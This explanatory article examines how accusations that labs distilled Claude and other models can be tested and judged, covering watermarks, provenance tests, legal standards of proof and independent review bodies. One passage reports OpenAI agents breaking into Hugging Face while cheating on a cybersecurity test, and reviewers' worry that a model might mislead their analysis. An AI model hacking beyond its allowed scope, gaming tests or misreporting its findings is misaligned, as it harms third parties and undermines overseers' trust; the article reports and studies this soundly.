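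Even a sound match shows only that the suspect model learned from marked text. The lab might have bought the text, or collected it from websites where other people had posted it. The 10% result suggests a little accidental copying would not trigger the test, but it also means a lab could hide deliberate distillation by mixing the marked text with enough other training data.

Anthropic announced Claude's watermark in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 among the models covered. Anthropic offers a detector to regulators, independent researchers and others, and warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive". The detector checks whether Claude processed a piece of text, not whether another model learned from Claude. The watermark is also sparser in code, where fewer words are interchangeable, and coding is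 one of the skills that the accused labs allegedly wanted.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, before that announcement, so Claude's new watermark is unlikely to help test the accusation against Moonshot. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, MeriTalk reported. He named no company and gave no technical evidence. He may have meant another provider's watermark, or used the word loosely for signs such as a model calling itself Claude.

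### Testing for copied weights

Some provenance tests check whether a developer built one model by modifying another's weights. This is different from distillation, which a lab can do without access to the original model's weights.

The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues at Stanford relies on the order of the training data. Developers usually shuffle their data at random, and a model retains examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. The original developer takes a sample of its training examples and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. If that probability tends to be higher for later examples, the suspect probably derives from the developer's model. An independent model should show no such pattern, even if it was trained on the same data, because the order was random.

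The correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but they are clear in a large sample. The researchers tested more than 40 modified versions of two families of open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. They also found that a model popular with researchers had apparently been trained on a different dataset from the one in its documentation.

A student model trained on Claude's answers would normally start from its own developer's weights, so it would be unlikely to carry traces of the order of Anthropic's training data. A negative result would therefore not clear a lab of distillation. A positive result would suggest that the lab had obtained Claude's weights, which would be far more serious than anything Anthropic or the US agencies have alleged in these cases.

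One method covers both copying and distillation. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) put a watermark into a model's weights so that text from a stolen copy would carry it. At a 1% false-positive rate, they detected 92.5% of the text on average, and about 80% after distilling the marked model into a student. But they designed the method to catch thieves who have the weights, not customers who only buy answers.

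### Kimi K3 and Claude

The official accusation against Kimi K3 named Fable 5 as its teacher but included no technical test. Eight researchers from seven institutions later found that K3's reasoning was strikingly similar to that of a Claude model, which is some evidence of a connection. The Stack reported that their study also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. One of the researchers, Joachim Schaeffer, told The Stack that the behaviour they saw was consistent with distillation but that "there's no proof", because they had only asked the models questions.

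This similarity is probably stronger evidence than a shared phrase or a mistaken name, because a lab is less likely to pick up much of Claude's hidden reasoning from the web by accident. But two labs that train models on similar problems may end up with similar reasoning. Moonshot could also have bought Claude's reasoning from someone else.

To turn the resemblance into a proper test, researchers would need to measure how closely the reasoning of unrelated models resembles Claude's. They could also compare how well K3 and an earlier Kimi model predict Claude's reasoning, but they would need the full text of that reasoning. Anthropic could supply it, which is one reason it matters who runs the test. The US agencies allege that Moonshot had already distilled Claude to improve Kimi K2. If so, the earlier model would already predict Claude's text fairly well, and the comparison might miss some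 of what K3 learned.

Even a convincing match between K3 and Claude might not show which version of Claude K3 learned from. Models from one company may share training data and behavior, so K3 could resemble Fable 5 because it learned from an older Claude model. Just Security reports that Moonshot has denied distilling K3 from any other model, and quotes Nathan Lambert's view that the timeline makes Fable 5 an unlikely teacher. Evidence that K3 learned from an older Claude model would undermine Moonshot's denial, but it would not confirm US officials' accusation.

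## What standard of proof should a public accusation meet?

A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before someone acts on a claim. An AI provider may close an account because its traffic looks suspicious, but a prosecutor who charges the account's owner must be ready to convince a jury. No law sets a standard specifically for public accusations of distillation, so accusers have to choose their own.

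### From suspicion to proof

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, by the Chinese and European legal scholars Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), describes four standards of proof that international courts have used. The table adds two from American law.

| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that justify suspicion | A brief police stop |
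| Probable cause | Reasonable grounds to believe that someone broke the law | An arrest or indictment |
| Prima facie evidence | Enough to establish a fact unless the other side rebuts it | The opening stage of many cases |
| Balance of probabilities | The claim is more likely true than false | Most civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | Proof that a newspaper knowingly or recklessly libelled a public figure |
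| Beyond reasonable doubt | No rational doubt remains | A criminal conviction |

Only the balance of probabilities corresponds to an obvious number, anything over 50%. Even that can mislead when an accusation has several parts. In the earlier example, a court that considered the four claims against the fictional lab separately would find each one proved, although the chance that all four were true was only 36%. Legal scholars call this the conjunction paradox. An accuser can avoid it by giving the probability of the whole accusation as well as of each part.

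Courts also hear from both sides, whereas a company that publishes an accusation applies the standard to its own evidence. A wrongly accused lab would have trouble getting a court to correct the accusation. If an American court treated the lab as a public figure, the lab would have to prove that the company knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. The lab generally can't sue the US government for libel.

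### Grave charges against a state

In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. Britain argued, among other things, that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help. In 1949 the court said that such a serious charge required more certainty than Britain's evidence provided.

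Albania still lost. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines because it kept a close watch on that coast, and held it responsible for failing to warn ships. The court accepted indirect evidence of what Albania knew because Albania controlled the area and Britain could not investigate freely there, but that evidence had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

The ICJ was similarly strict in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's accusation of genocide against Serbia. It required "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave charges, a standard Chen and colleagues consider close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Serbia had given Bosnian Serb forces money and weapons, but the court did not find that Serbia had directed or controlled the massacre at Srebrenica. It did hold Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide there.

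Distillation is far less serious than genocide or mining a shipping lane, so a court would probably not require fully conclusive evidence that Beijing had ordered it. But in both cases the court distinguished what a government did from what it knew about or failed to stop, and an accuser should do the same.

### When does a company act for a state?

The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules for this in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Most governments and courts treat the relevant articles as binding customary law, and four of them could apply to a private AI lab.

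| Article | When a company's act counts as the state's | What this could mean for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The company depends completely on the state and is merely its instrument | A ministry makes all the lab's decisions |
| 5 | The law gives the company governmental powers, and it acts in that role | A law makes the lab collect foreign intelligence |
| 8 | The state instructs, directs or controls the act | An official orders the lab to query Claude |
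| 11 | The state acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own | The government publicly takes responsibility for the campaign |

Article 8 is the most likely to matter. Under the majority view, "control" means effective control of the particular operation from start to finish, including the power to make it fail. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, which a state met by supporting an organised armed group and helping plan its activities. Some scholars want to apply that test to hackers, but Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say the law has changed, and a commercial lab isn't an armed group anyway.

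A state's sympathy, encouragement, funding or toleration does not satisfy Article 8. US agencies claimed in September 2026 that Beijing was likely aware of distillation. That awareness would therefore not make the campaigns acts of the Chinese state, even if the agencies were certain of it.

Financial support from the Chinese state also does not show that Beijing controlled any particular extraction campaign. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, says that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help Chinese developers keep operating despite heavy losses. The committees' chairmen conclude that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". That may still be a good reason to keep their models out of government offices.

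A state's knowledge of an operation could support a different accusation, as it did against Albania. The European scholars in Chen's group think a state must at least stop an ongoing wrongful cyber operation that comes from its infrastructure. An accuser relying on that duty would have to show that Beijing knew of a campaign in time to stop it. The accuser would also have to explain why distillation is wrongful under international law, which is much harder than showing that a customer broke a company's terms of service.

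### Must an accuser show its evidence?

In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including some from China and the United States, agreed that accusations that a state organised wrongful cyber acts "should be substantiated". They added that evidence that an attack came from a country may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government. The word "should" makes this an expectation rather than a legal duty, and the experts did not say how much evidence an accuser should provide or who should see it. The norm covers only accusations against states, so a company such as Moonshot can't invoke it on its own behalf.

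*The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) proposes a stricter rule, under which international law would require a government that publicly blames another state for a cyberattack to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. The addresses that US agencies published after the Democratic National Committee hack would have failed this test, while the passports and equipment that the Dutch displayed in 2018 would probably have passed.

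The September 2026 advisory on distillation would fail on the question of who ran the accounts, although readers could check some of its dates.

The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have resisted such legal standards, maintaining that public attribution is a political decision. Chen and colleagues found no state that accepts a legal duty to disclose its evidence. However, Russia has said that accusers should supply technical evidence, and Germany thinks explaining an allegation can make it more legitimate.

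Governments worry that being required to disclose evidence would expose their sources, and that clearing it for release would slow their response. The FBI took 19 days after its first statement on the Sony hack to release one more fact about North Korean IP addresses.

Eichensehr's rule would limit both problems because it applies only when a government chooses to accuse another state publicly. A government that might lose a source by exposing it could stay silent in public and still warn victims or strengthen its defences. A government that did make an accusation would not have to publish the particular evidence that convinced it, as the charges in the Sony case showed.

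Her rule would still force a government to choose between dropping an accusation and exposing its source when the only evidence of a state's role is an intercepted call or a human source. Eichensehr thinks governments that resist the rule are shortsighted, since well-supported accusations help establish how states actually behave and what rules they should follow. That benefit is long-term, though, while an agency that exposes its only source inside a foreign ministry loses that source immediately.

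The case for disclosure is stronger for distillation, because publishing a banned server's address endangers nobody's life. A provider can also often publish indicators that no longer work.

Eichensehr's proposal covers accusations between states, so it would not bind Anthropic or OpenAI. She hoped that clear standards for governments would also make accusations by private organisations more consistent. Companies could adopt the cross-checking test voluntarily.

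Chen's group disagreed about what follows when an accuser withholds its evidence. The Chinese scholars emphasised that a mistaken accusation could lead to unjustified retaliation, but accepted that a false accusation may not be unlawful in itself if it damages only a state's reputation. They also argued that a government should not base a public accusation on evidence it gathered illegally. The European scholars replied that a government could use such evidence if the accusation was correct, although it would remain responsible for the illegal gathering. The ICJ took a similar approach in the Corfu Channel case, where it condemned the Royal Navy for sweeping mines in Albanian waters without permission but used the evidence the sweep produced.

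### Should the standard rise with the consequences?

International law sets no general standard of proof for attribution. According to *Attribution*, from NATO's cyber defence research centre in Estonia (CCDCOE), a state considering its response must act as a reasonable state would in similar circumstances. Chen and colleagues report that most experts favour a sliding scale, with stronger proof required for more severe responses.

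The centre also published Davis's proposal for such a scale, *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution*. Davis pointed out that existing law oddly allows a state to make a reasonable mistake when it uses military force in self-defence, but not when it takes countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts in response to another state's wrongdoing. A state taking countermeasures in effect needs proof beyond reasonable doubt that it is blaming the right state. Davis would instead require a balance of probabilities for countermeasures and clear and convincing evidence for self-defence.

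This scale would not decide most distillation cases, because a country can usually restrict its own exports or refuse to do business with a foreign company without showing that another state broke international law. The reasoning behind the scale is still useful for deciding how much evidence an accuser should have.

Simple arithmetic supports a sliding scale. Suppose acting against an innocent lab does harm W, and failing to act against a guilty one does harm M. If p is the probability of guilt, acting does less expected harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, or equivalently when p is greater than W / (W + M). If a provider thinks wrongly suspending an account does half as much harm as letting a distiller continue, it should act when p is above one third. If a government thinks wrongly freezing a company's assets does nine times as much harm as failing to act against a guilty company, it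 should require p to be above 90%.

But under the formula, a severe penalty does not automatically require more proof. Officials who consider distillation a threat to national security will give M a high value, which lowers the threshold. They should then explain what harm would come from waiting for better evidence. Delay could be disastrous during a military attack, but an export restriction imposed in December may work about as well as one imposed in October.

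A sliding scale is also hard to apply to accusations because the accuser does not control how others act on them. A provider might name a lab on moderate evidence, intending only to warn other providers. Customers might then cancel contracts, or officials might cite the accusation to justify sanctions. The House committees drew on the September advisory in November, for example, and their report recommends penalising illicit extraction. If each organisation relies on the previous one's accusation, the penalties can become more severe without anyone obtaining better evidence.

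Accusers should therefore choose a standard that fits the consequences they can foresee, including what others are likely to do. They should also consider whether the accused will get a chance to respond. The following scale is one reasonable way to choose.

| Step | What the accuser needs to show | Suggested standard |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Traffic that looks like extraction | Reasonable suspicion, with a prompt appeal |
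| Name a company publicly | Extraction, and that the company ran the accounts | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Put a company on an export list for distilling | The same, and why the conduct threatens national security | Clear and convincing evidence of the conduct |
| Freeze a company's assets | Every claim the government gives as a reason | Clear and convincing evidence, with a way to challenge it |
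| Win damages in court | A breach and the loss it caused | Balance of probabilities, after both sides have been heard |

On this scale, a provider needs stronger evidence to name a company publicly than to win damages from it. A defendant can demand the provider's records and question its witnesses before losing anything, but a company named in a blog post may lose customers the same day. An export listing also names the company, so it should require at least as much evidence as a blog post.

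The main drawback of this scale is that some guilty labs would escape public blame because a provider was only 70% sure. The provider could still ban the accounts, warn other companies privately, and publish what it knows about the campaign without naming anyone.

### The tests for export listing and sanctions

US officials apply less demanding legal tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Commerce Department's Entity List, which already includes Zhipu. Under BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities*, a committee of officials may list an organisation if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

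The Entity List test requires "specific and articulable facts", the phrase the Supreme Court used in 1968 to describe what a police officer needs before stopping someone on the street. It is therefore among the lowest legal standards of proof. The conduct also doesn't have to be illegal. An organisation can count as a significant risk because of something outside its control, such as its government's refusal to allow inspections.

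A low standard makes some sense for a rule meant to prevent future harm. Officials may reasonably block shipments of advanced chips to a company before proving that it will misuse them. But the public may take a listing as proof that the accusation against the company is true. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had listed no company over distillation as of October.

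Another option is the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022*. It covers foreign people and companies that the President judges have "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to Americans. The theft must also contribute to a significant threat to US security, foreign policy or economic health, according to a summary in BillSponsor's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2021*. The President must then impose sanctions, such as freezing property or blocking exports. A responsible company's chief executive and board members may also face sanctions.

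This law would be harder to use against a distiller, because a model's outputs may not be trade secrets. The government was also slow to start using it. Morgan Lewis' *An Initial Look at PAIPA’s Scope and Legal Risks* (2023) found that the first deadlines had passed by August 2023 without any reported action. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the think tank IAPS, still recommends that officials consider both this law and the Entity List. IAPS also wants the White House to say which legal powers it intends to use, which would tell accused companies what the government has to show.

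### What H.R. 8283 would require

Congress is considering a bill to address distillation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop or improve another model. The person querying the model must also have either evaded access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms of service that forbid such use.

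Under the bill, officials could infer the purpose of the queries from all the circumstances, including their volume, pattern and timing, their focus on particular capabilities, the use of coordinated accounts, and any match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on most of these when it accused three Chinese labs in February.

Within 180 days, the State Department and other agencies would have to determine which foreign organisations had carried out model extraction attacks. The State Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", but could not include a provider's confidential information without permission from that provider. A committee would vote on whether to add certain organisations to the Entity List, and the President could freeze their American assets.

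The bill as introduced does not say how sure officials must be before they list anyone, and it does not give the accused a right to see the evidence or reply before publication. The current wording may differ, because the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 in April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen urged the government to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

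The three tests treat the six claims very differently.

| Claim | Entity List | 2022 trade-secret law | H.R. 8283 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | One possible reason for listing | Must amount to significant theft | Required, but officials may infer its purpose |
| Operator | The company must be involved or pose a risk | The company must have taken part or benefitted | Required |
| Use in training | Not required | Could show that the company benefitted | Not required |
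| Effect on capability | Not required | Could show how serious the theft was | Not required |
| State role | Not required | Not required | Officials must report any they find, but listing does not depend on it |
| Wrongfulness | Conduct need not be illegal | Theft of trade secrets | Evasion, false credentials or a breach of terms |

The government could therefore lawfully penalise a lab under the Entity List rules or H.R. 8283 without showing that the lab's model learned anything from an American one. Officials who announce such a penalty should not present it as a finding that the model is a copy.

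Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports H.R. 8283 but wants better protection against mistakes. She expects the bill's public list to rely largely on what AI companies tell the government, and argues that each listing should come with a public summary of the evidence, even if the sources stay secret. She also objects to basing federal sanctions on terms of service, which are private contracts that providers can change. She would instead require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction.

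Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* is more favourable to the bill. It points out that agencies already base Entity List decisions and sanctions on evidence the public can't see, and that a public list and regular reports to Congress would make some of that work visible. It also expresses hope that the required assessment would show how much each lab depends on distillation, which the public evidence does not. The bill as introduced calls for information on the attackers' methods and the consequences of successful attacks, but it does not expressly ask how much each model gained, so the assessment could leave that out.

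A public summary for each listing is a modest request. It would make the list much more useful, because other governments and companies could see whether a listing was based on months of traced accounts or on one provider's report. Officials would also need to state in the summary which of the six claims they had accepted.

Congress may also give companies better guidance on evidence. A separate bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) help companies counter distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Maldonado wants NIST to develop standards for detecting extraction and supporting attribution, whether or not sanctions follow.

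### What a well-formed accusation would say

For each of the six claims, an accuser should give a probability and, in a separate sentence, its confidence in the evidence. It should say what evidence it is publishing, what it is withholding and why, and which other explanations it considered. If it has no evidence for a claim, it should say so.

| Claim | Evidence it could publish | Evidence it may need to withhold | Explanation to rule out |
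|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Sample prompts, dates and counting rules | Detection methods and customers' data | Benchmarking or another heavy commercial use |
| Operator | Banned addresses, or details that match the lab's public code | Payment records and names of informants | A reseller, a contractor or a false flag |
| Use in training | A provenance test, with the number of models tested | A secret watermark key | Outputs bought or copied from elsewhere, or never used |
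| Effect on capability | Comparisons of similar models, with scores | Leaked internal documents | The lab's own research, or more computing power |
| State role | Official orders, contracts or public statements | Intercepted messages and human sources | A company acting for profit |
| Wrongfulness | The contract terms or law in question | Confidential legal advice | Permission, or a breach by the reseller alone |

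The accuser should also say whether each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true, so that readers can combine them.

Withholding evidence shouldn't count against an accuser who has a good reason, but it should limit what the accuser expects readers to believe. Readers can assess a specific reason, such as "We cannot publish these payment records because they name innocent customers", but "for security reasons" could cover almost anything. Where possible, the accuser should at least describe the kind of record it is withholding and say whether it comes from the same source as the published evidence.

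### Rewriting a vague accusation

Suppose a fictional provider, Halden, accuses a fictional lab, Corvane:

> Corvane has stolen our technology on an industrial scale. We have high confidence that it used our model to build Tern 2, with its government's knowledge.

"High confidence" seems to cover who ran the accounts, how Corvane trained Tern 2 and what its government knew. Readers can't tell what evidence supports any of these, or how much Halden thinks Tern 2 gained. With more invented facts, Halden could have written this instead:

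> Each probability below assumes that the earlier claims are true. It is almost certain (about 97%) that someone used 9,200 accounts to collect training data from us between 3 March and 20 April. We have high confidence in this judgement because we have complete logs and the accounts shared 212 unusual prompt templates. We are publishing 40 templates and withholding the rest to protect our detection methods. We considered benchmarking, but it would not explain thousands of false names. Corvane very likely (about 90%) ran 7,900 of these accounts, and we do not know who ran the others. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. Eleven requests contained names of software functions that Corvane first published on 25 May, and a cloud company's separate records confirm the dates of the requests. We are publishing the function names and dates. Payment records link the eleven requests to the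 other accounts we attribute to Corvane, but we are withholding them because they identify a reseller's innocent customers. We could not rule out a contractor working for another company. Corvane likely (about 65%) trained Tern 2 on some of our replies. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on the content of the requests and on Tern 2's release five weeks after the requests stopped. We have not run a provenance test, and we are not withholding any evidence on this point. Corvane may have discarded the replies. We make no judgement about their effect on Tern 2's capability, because we cannot compare it with a version trained without them. Corvane has received a government grant, but we have no evidence that any official knew of the campaign or directed it, and we do not allege that anyone did. Whoever opened the accounts very likely (about 90%) broke our terms by giving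 false names. We have high confidence in this judgement because we have checked a large sample of the names. We are publishing the terms but not the names, some of which belong to real people. We could not rule out that a reseller opened the accounts without Corvane's knowledge. We do not allege theft of trade secrets. We sent these findings to Corvane on 2 June. It denied them on 9 June, and we are publishing its reply in full.

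The first two probabilities multiply to about 87%, so Halden has a fairly strong case that Corvane ran an extraction campaign. The chance that Corvane also trained Tern 2 on the replies is only about 57%, which is just above the balance of probabilities and well short of clear and convincing evidence. Halden's headline should be about the accounts, not Tern 2, because many readers will see only the headline.

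The new statement is much longer, and it gives Corvane some help, because its engineers will learn that the function names identified them and will remove such names from future requests. Halden might reasonably wait to publish until it has closed all the accounts. But the statement also gives Corvane a fair chance to respond. If the function names had appeared in someone else's public code before March, for example, Corvane could point to that code, and Halden would have to lower its 90% estimate.

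## Who could assess a disputed accusation independently?

Even if every accuser wrote as carefully as the fictional Halden, readers would still depend on the accuser's account of its own logs. An outside reviewer could check those logs, and perhaps the accused lab's training data too. Specialists have proposed bodies to check cyber accusations since at least 2014, but the most powerful governments haven't backed any of them.

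### Three designs for an attribution body

In 2014 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposed a council of states that would investigate cyber incidents and recommend ways to calm the resulting disputes. In June 2016 Microsoft's *From Articulation to Implementation* proposed a body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments and companies would submit evidence to technical experts, who would test it through peer review. Microsoft wanted the experts to come from many countries, including at least the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It suggested starting with a few kinds of attack, including the theft of trade secrets.

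Microsoft then paid the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, to study the idea. In *Stateless Attribution*, Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) recommended a consortium with no government members. They argued that states rely on evidence they won't share, make accusations for political purposes, and would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own hacking.

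| | Atlantic Council, 2014 | Microsoft, 2016 | RAND, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations |
| Main source of evidence | Joint investigations by states, sometimes with companies | Material that governments and companies submit | The victim's network |
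| Role of states | They run it | They take part | They may volunteer evidence |
| Output | Findings, and recommendations or referral to another body | A technical analysis, published in some cases | A public report on every case |

RAND's plan is the most detailed. A team of investigators, usually fewer than ten, would examine the victim's records under a confidentiality agreement, while other members of the proposed organization looked for flaws in the team's findings. Members who disagreed could write a minority opinion. The accused and other interested parties would have a fixed period to respond before publication.

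But only the victim could request an investigation. In a distillation dispute the provider would be the victim, so an accused lab could not ask the consortium to clear its name.

The Internet Governance Project (2017) supported keeping states out of the consortium, which it compared with the private bodies that coordinate the internet. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, proposed a looser network of organisations that would review one another's attributions. Shany and Schmitt (2020), in *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations*, thought such a mechanism had the best prospects if it served smaller countries, which may be unable to investigate an attack themselves or persuade others to respond to it.

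### Why the proposals stalled

Shany and Schmitt based their conclusions partly on workshops with officials, lawyers and technical experts. The main obstacle was that powerful states saw no need for a new body. They already had intelligence agencies, allies and ways to retaliate, and some preferred to keep the freedom that unclear law gives them.

Each design also had its own weakness. A council of states could easily become politicised. Some participants distrusted Microsoft's motives, and governments were unlikely to hand a sensitive judgement to a private consortium they could not influence. Efrony, writing for the Hebrew University's cyber law programme, wrote that technical evidence alone rarely establishes a state's responsibility, so an investigator needs help from capable states. RAND accepted that its consortium would sometimes have to announce that it could not reach a conclusion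 without government intelligence.

In 2019 Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation set up the CyberPeace Institute. Shany and Schmitt describe it more as a source of information for others making attributions than as an attribution body.

The lack of interest among powerful states is a smaller problem for accusations of distillation, because two companies could agree to a review without a treaty. The reviewers could also settle much of the dispute without deciding what role, if any, a state played.

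### What rival firms and university labs have checked

With no official body to do it, specialists have checked some attributions informally. After the Sony hack, the security firm Novetta led a group of companies in a project called Operation Blockbuster. Their analysis supported the US government's accusation, although Novetta did not blame a state. When someone flooded the code-sharing site GitHub with traffic in 2015, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley helped trace the attack to equipment in China. After the hack of the Democratic National Committee, CrowdStrike shared its data with other security firms.

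These checks worked because several teams could examine the same malware or observe the same attack. But the volunteers chose their own cases, and a group like Operation Blockbuster had no duty to continue after its report.

Outsiders can do similar work on a finished model, as eight researchers did when they compared Kimi K3's reasoning with Claude's. But rival firms cannot study the accounts behind an alleged extraction campaign unless the provider shares its logs.

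### The rise and fall of the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried a standing panel for cyber incidents. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work the next year within the Department of Homeland Security, with both government officials and private specialists as members. According to Gizmodo, it reviewed the Log4Shell software flaw, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the 2023 break-in to Microsoft Exchange email accounts. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in, which suggests that a mixed panel can criticise a powerful firm.

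The board was meant to draw lessons from incidents and could not compel anyone to give evidence. In late 2024 it began examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into nine American telecommunications companies, Cybersecurity Dive reported. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the acting head of DHS dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees in a memo. It cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and did not name the board, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*.

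In May, the Office of Senator Warner (2025) said the dismissals had "effectively terminated" the Salt Typhoon inquiry. One dismissed member said the board had needed a few years to learn how to run an investigation, and a former member expected any successors to start almost from scratch (Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025)). One official had ended the inquiry with a memo, so a panel on distillation would need members whom no government or company in the dispute could dismiss during a case.

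### What OpenAI let outsiders see in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then gave outsiders confidential access to its records. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of this access in unusual detail.

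OpenAI gave the reviewers about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Most transcripts were so long that the reviewers left much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and read only a few excerpts themselves. Some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. The reviewers also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the model most involved in the attack. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions for the review, which did not cover the company's safeguards or its handling of the incident.

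OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. But the reviewers could state at the start of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they weren't allowed to mention, and they said it had not. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that fear of discouraging future invitations had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

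OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI gave them a much broader set. To check that set for gaps, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. A reviewer could check a provider's logs the same way, by picking payments or cloud records at random and looking for the matching requests in the logs.

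OpenAI also engaged CrowdStrike "to validate key findings". The introduction to its technical report does not specify which findings or what CrowdStrike saw, so readers learn much less from CrowdStrike's involvement than from METR's.

This precedent shows that an AI company can open sensitive records to outsiders within weeks. But OpenAI had already admitted the break-in, held nearly all the evidence and invited people to study its own models. In a distillation dispute, the provider would ask reviewers to confirm that a competitor had misbehaved. That competitor would hold half of the evidence and might deny the accusation.

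METR wants future investigators to have deeper access, including being able to search training data with an AI classifier and test what happens when a developer leaves out part of that data (The Decoder). In a distillation case, such access would help reviewers assess whether the developer trained on the disputed outputs and how that affected its model's capabilities.

### An illustrative review procedure

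Nobody has adopted the following illustrative procedure. Suppose Halden and Corvane, the fictional provider and lab, agree to a review by five people. Each company nominates one reviewer, and those two choose the other three.

**1. Halden commits to its evidence.** Before it accuses anyone, Halden runs its logs through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint. Halden publishes the fingerprint, which is called a cryptographic commitment, and keeps the logs secret.

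Halden should commit to each record separately, after adding a random string so that outsiders cannot guess a record and test the guess. It should then combine the fingerprints in pairs, repeat this with the results until one fingerprint is left, and publish that one. Later it can prove that a record was in the log by revealing the record and one fingerprint from each level. For a log of 16 million exchanges, about the number in Anthropic's February accusation, the proof for one record needs only 24 fingerprints.

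In the earlier example, Halden relied on requests from March and April that contained function names Corvane first published on 25 May. If Halden had published its fingerprint on 1 May, Corvane could not argue that Halden had copied the names from the public code and inserted them into its logs.

**2. The reviewers sample the logs.** Halden commits to all its traffic for the period, including accounts it does not suspect. The reviewers then draw accounts using a public source of random numbers that neither company controls. They read the logs for those accounts in a secure room, with customers' names hidden where possible. Those who classify the accounts aren't told which ones Halden suspects.

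Halden attributed 7,900 accounts to Corvane. If the reviewers check 300 of them and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong. If they find 30 mistakes, their best estimate is that about 790 of the 7,900 are wrong, give or take about 260. These estimates hold only if the reviewers can recognise a mistake, which will be difficult if a transfer station carried the traffic.

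**3. Corvane responds.** Corvane can contest the link, for example by showing that a contractor had the function names before March. It can also commit to its training records and let the reviewers search them for long passages from Halden's replies. The reviewers search on Corvane's premises and take away only the matches and a count. A match would show that Halden's text was in the data, though Corvane might have bought it from a vendor.

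**4. The reviewers run a blind provenance test.** Both companies agree on the test and its threshold in advance. One team collects answers from Tern 2, from 19 comparable models that did not learn from Halden's, and from a few that did. It removes the models' names before a second team scores the answers. The few models that did learn from Halden's show whether the test can detect such learning. With only 19 models in the other group, the risk of a false match is still 1 in 20. More would lower that risk, but finding many more recent models free of Halden's text could be impossible.

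**5. The panel reports on each of the six claims.** It gives a probability and a confidence level for each claim, applies the standard of proof the companies agreed at the start, and includes any dissent. It will usually have to write "not assessed" for capability, unless Corvane lets the reviewers compare model versions trained with and without Halden's replies. For wrongfulness, it can find facts, such as the use of false names, and leave the legal question to a court. Both companies get two weeks to reply. They may ask the panel to remove secrets, but they can't change a finding, and the panel marks every removal.

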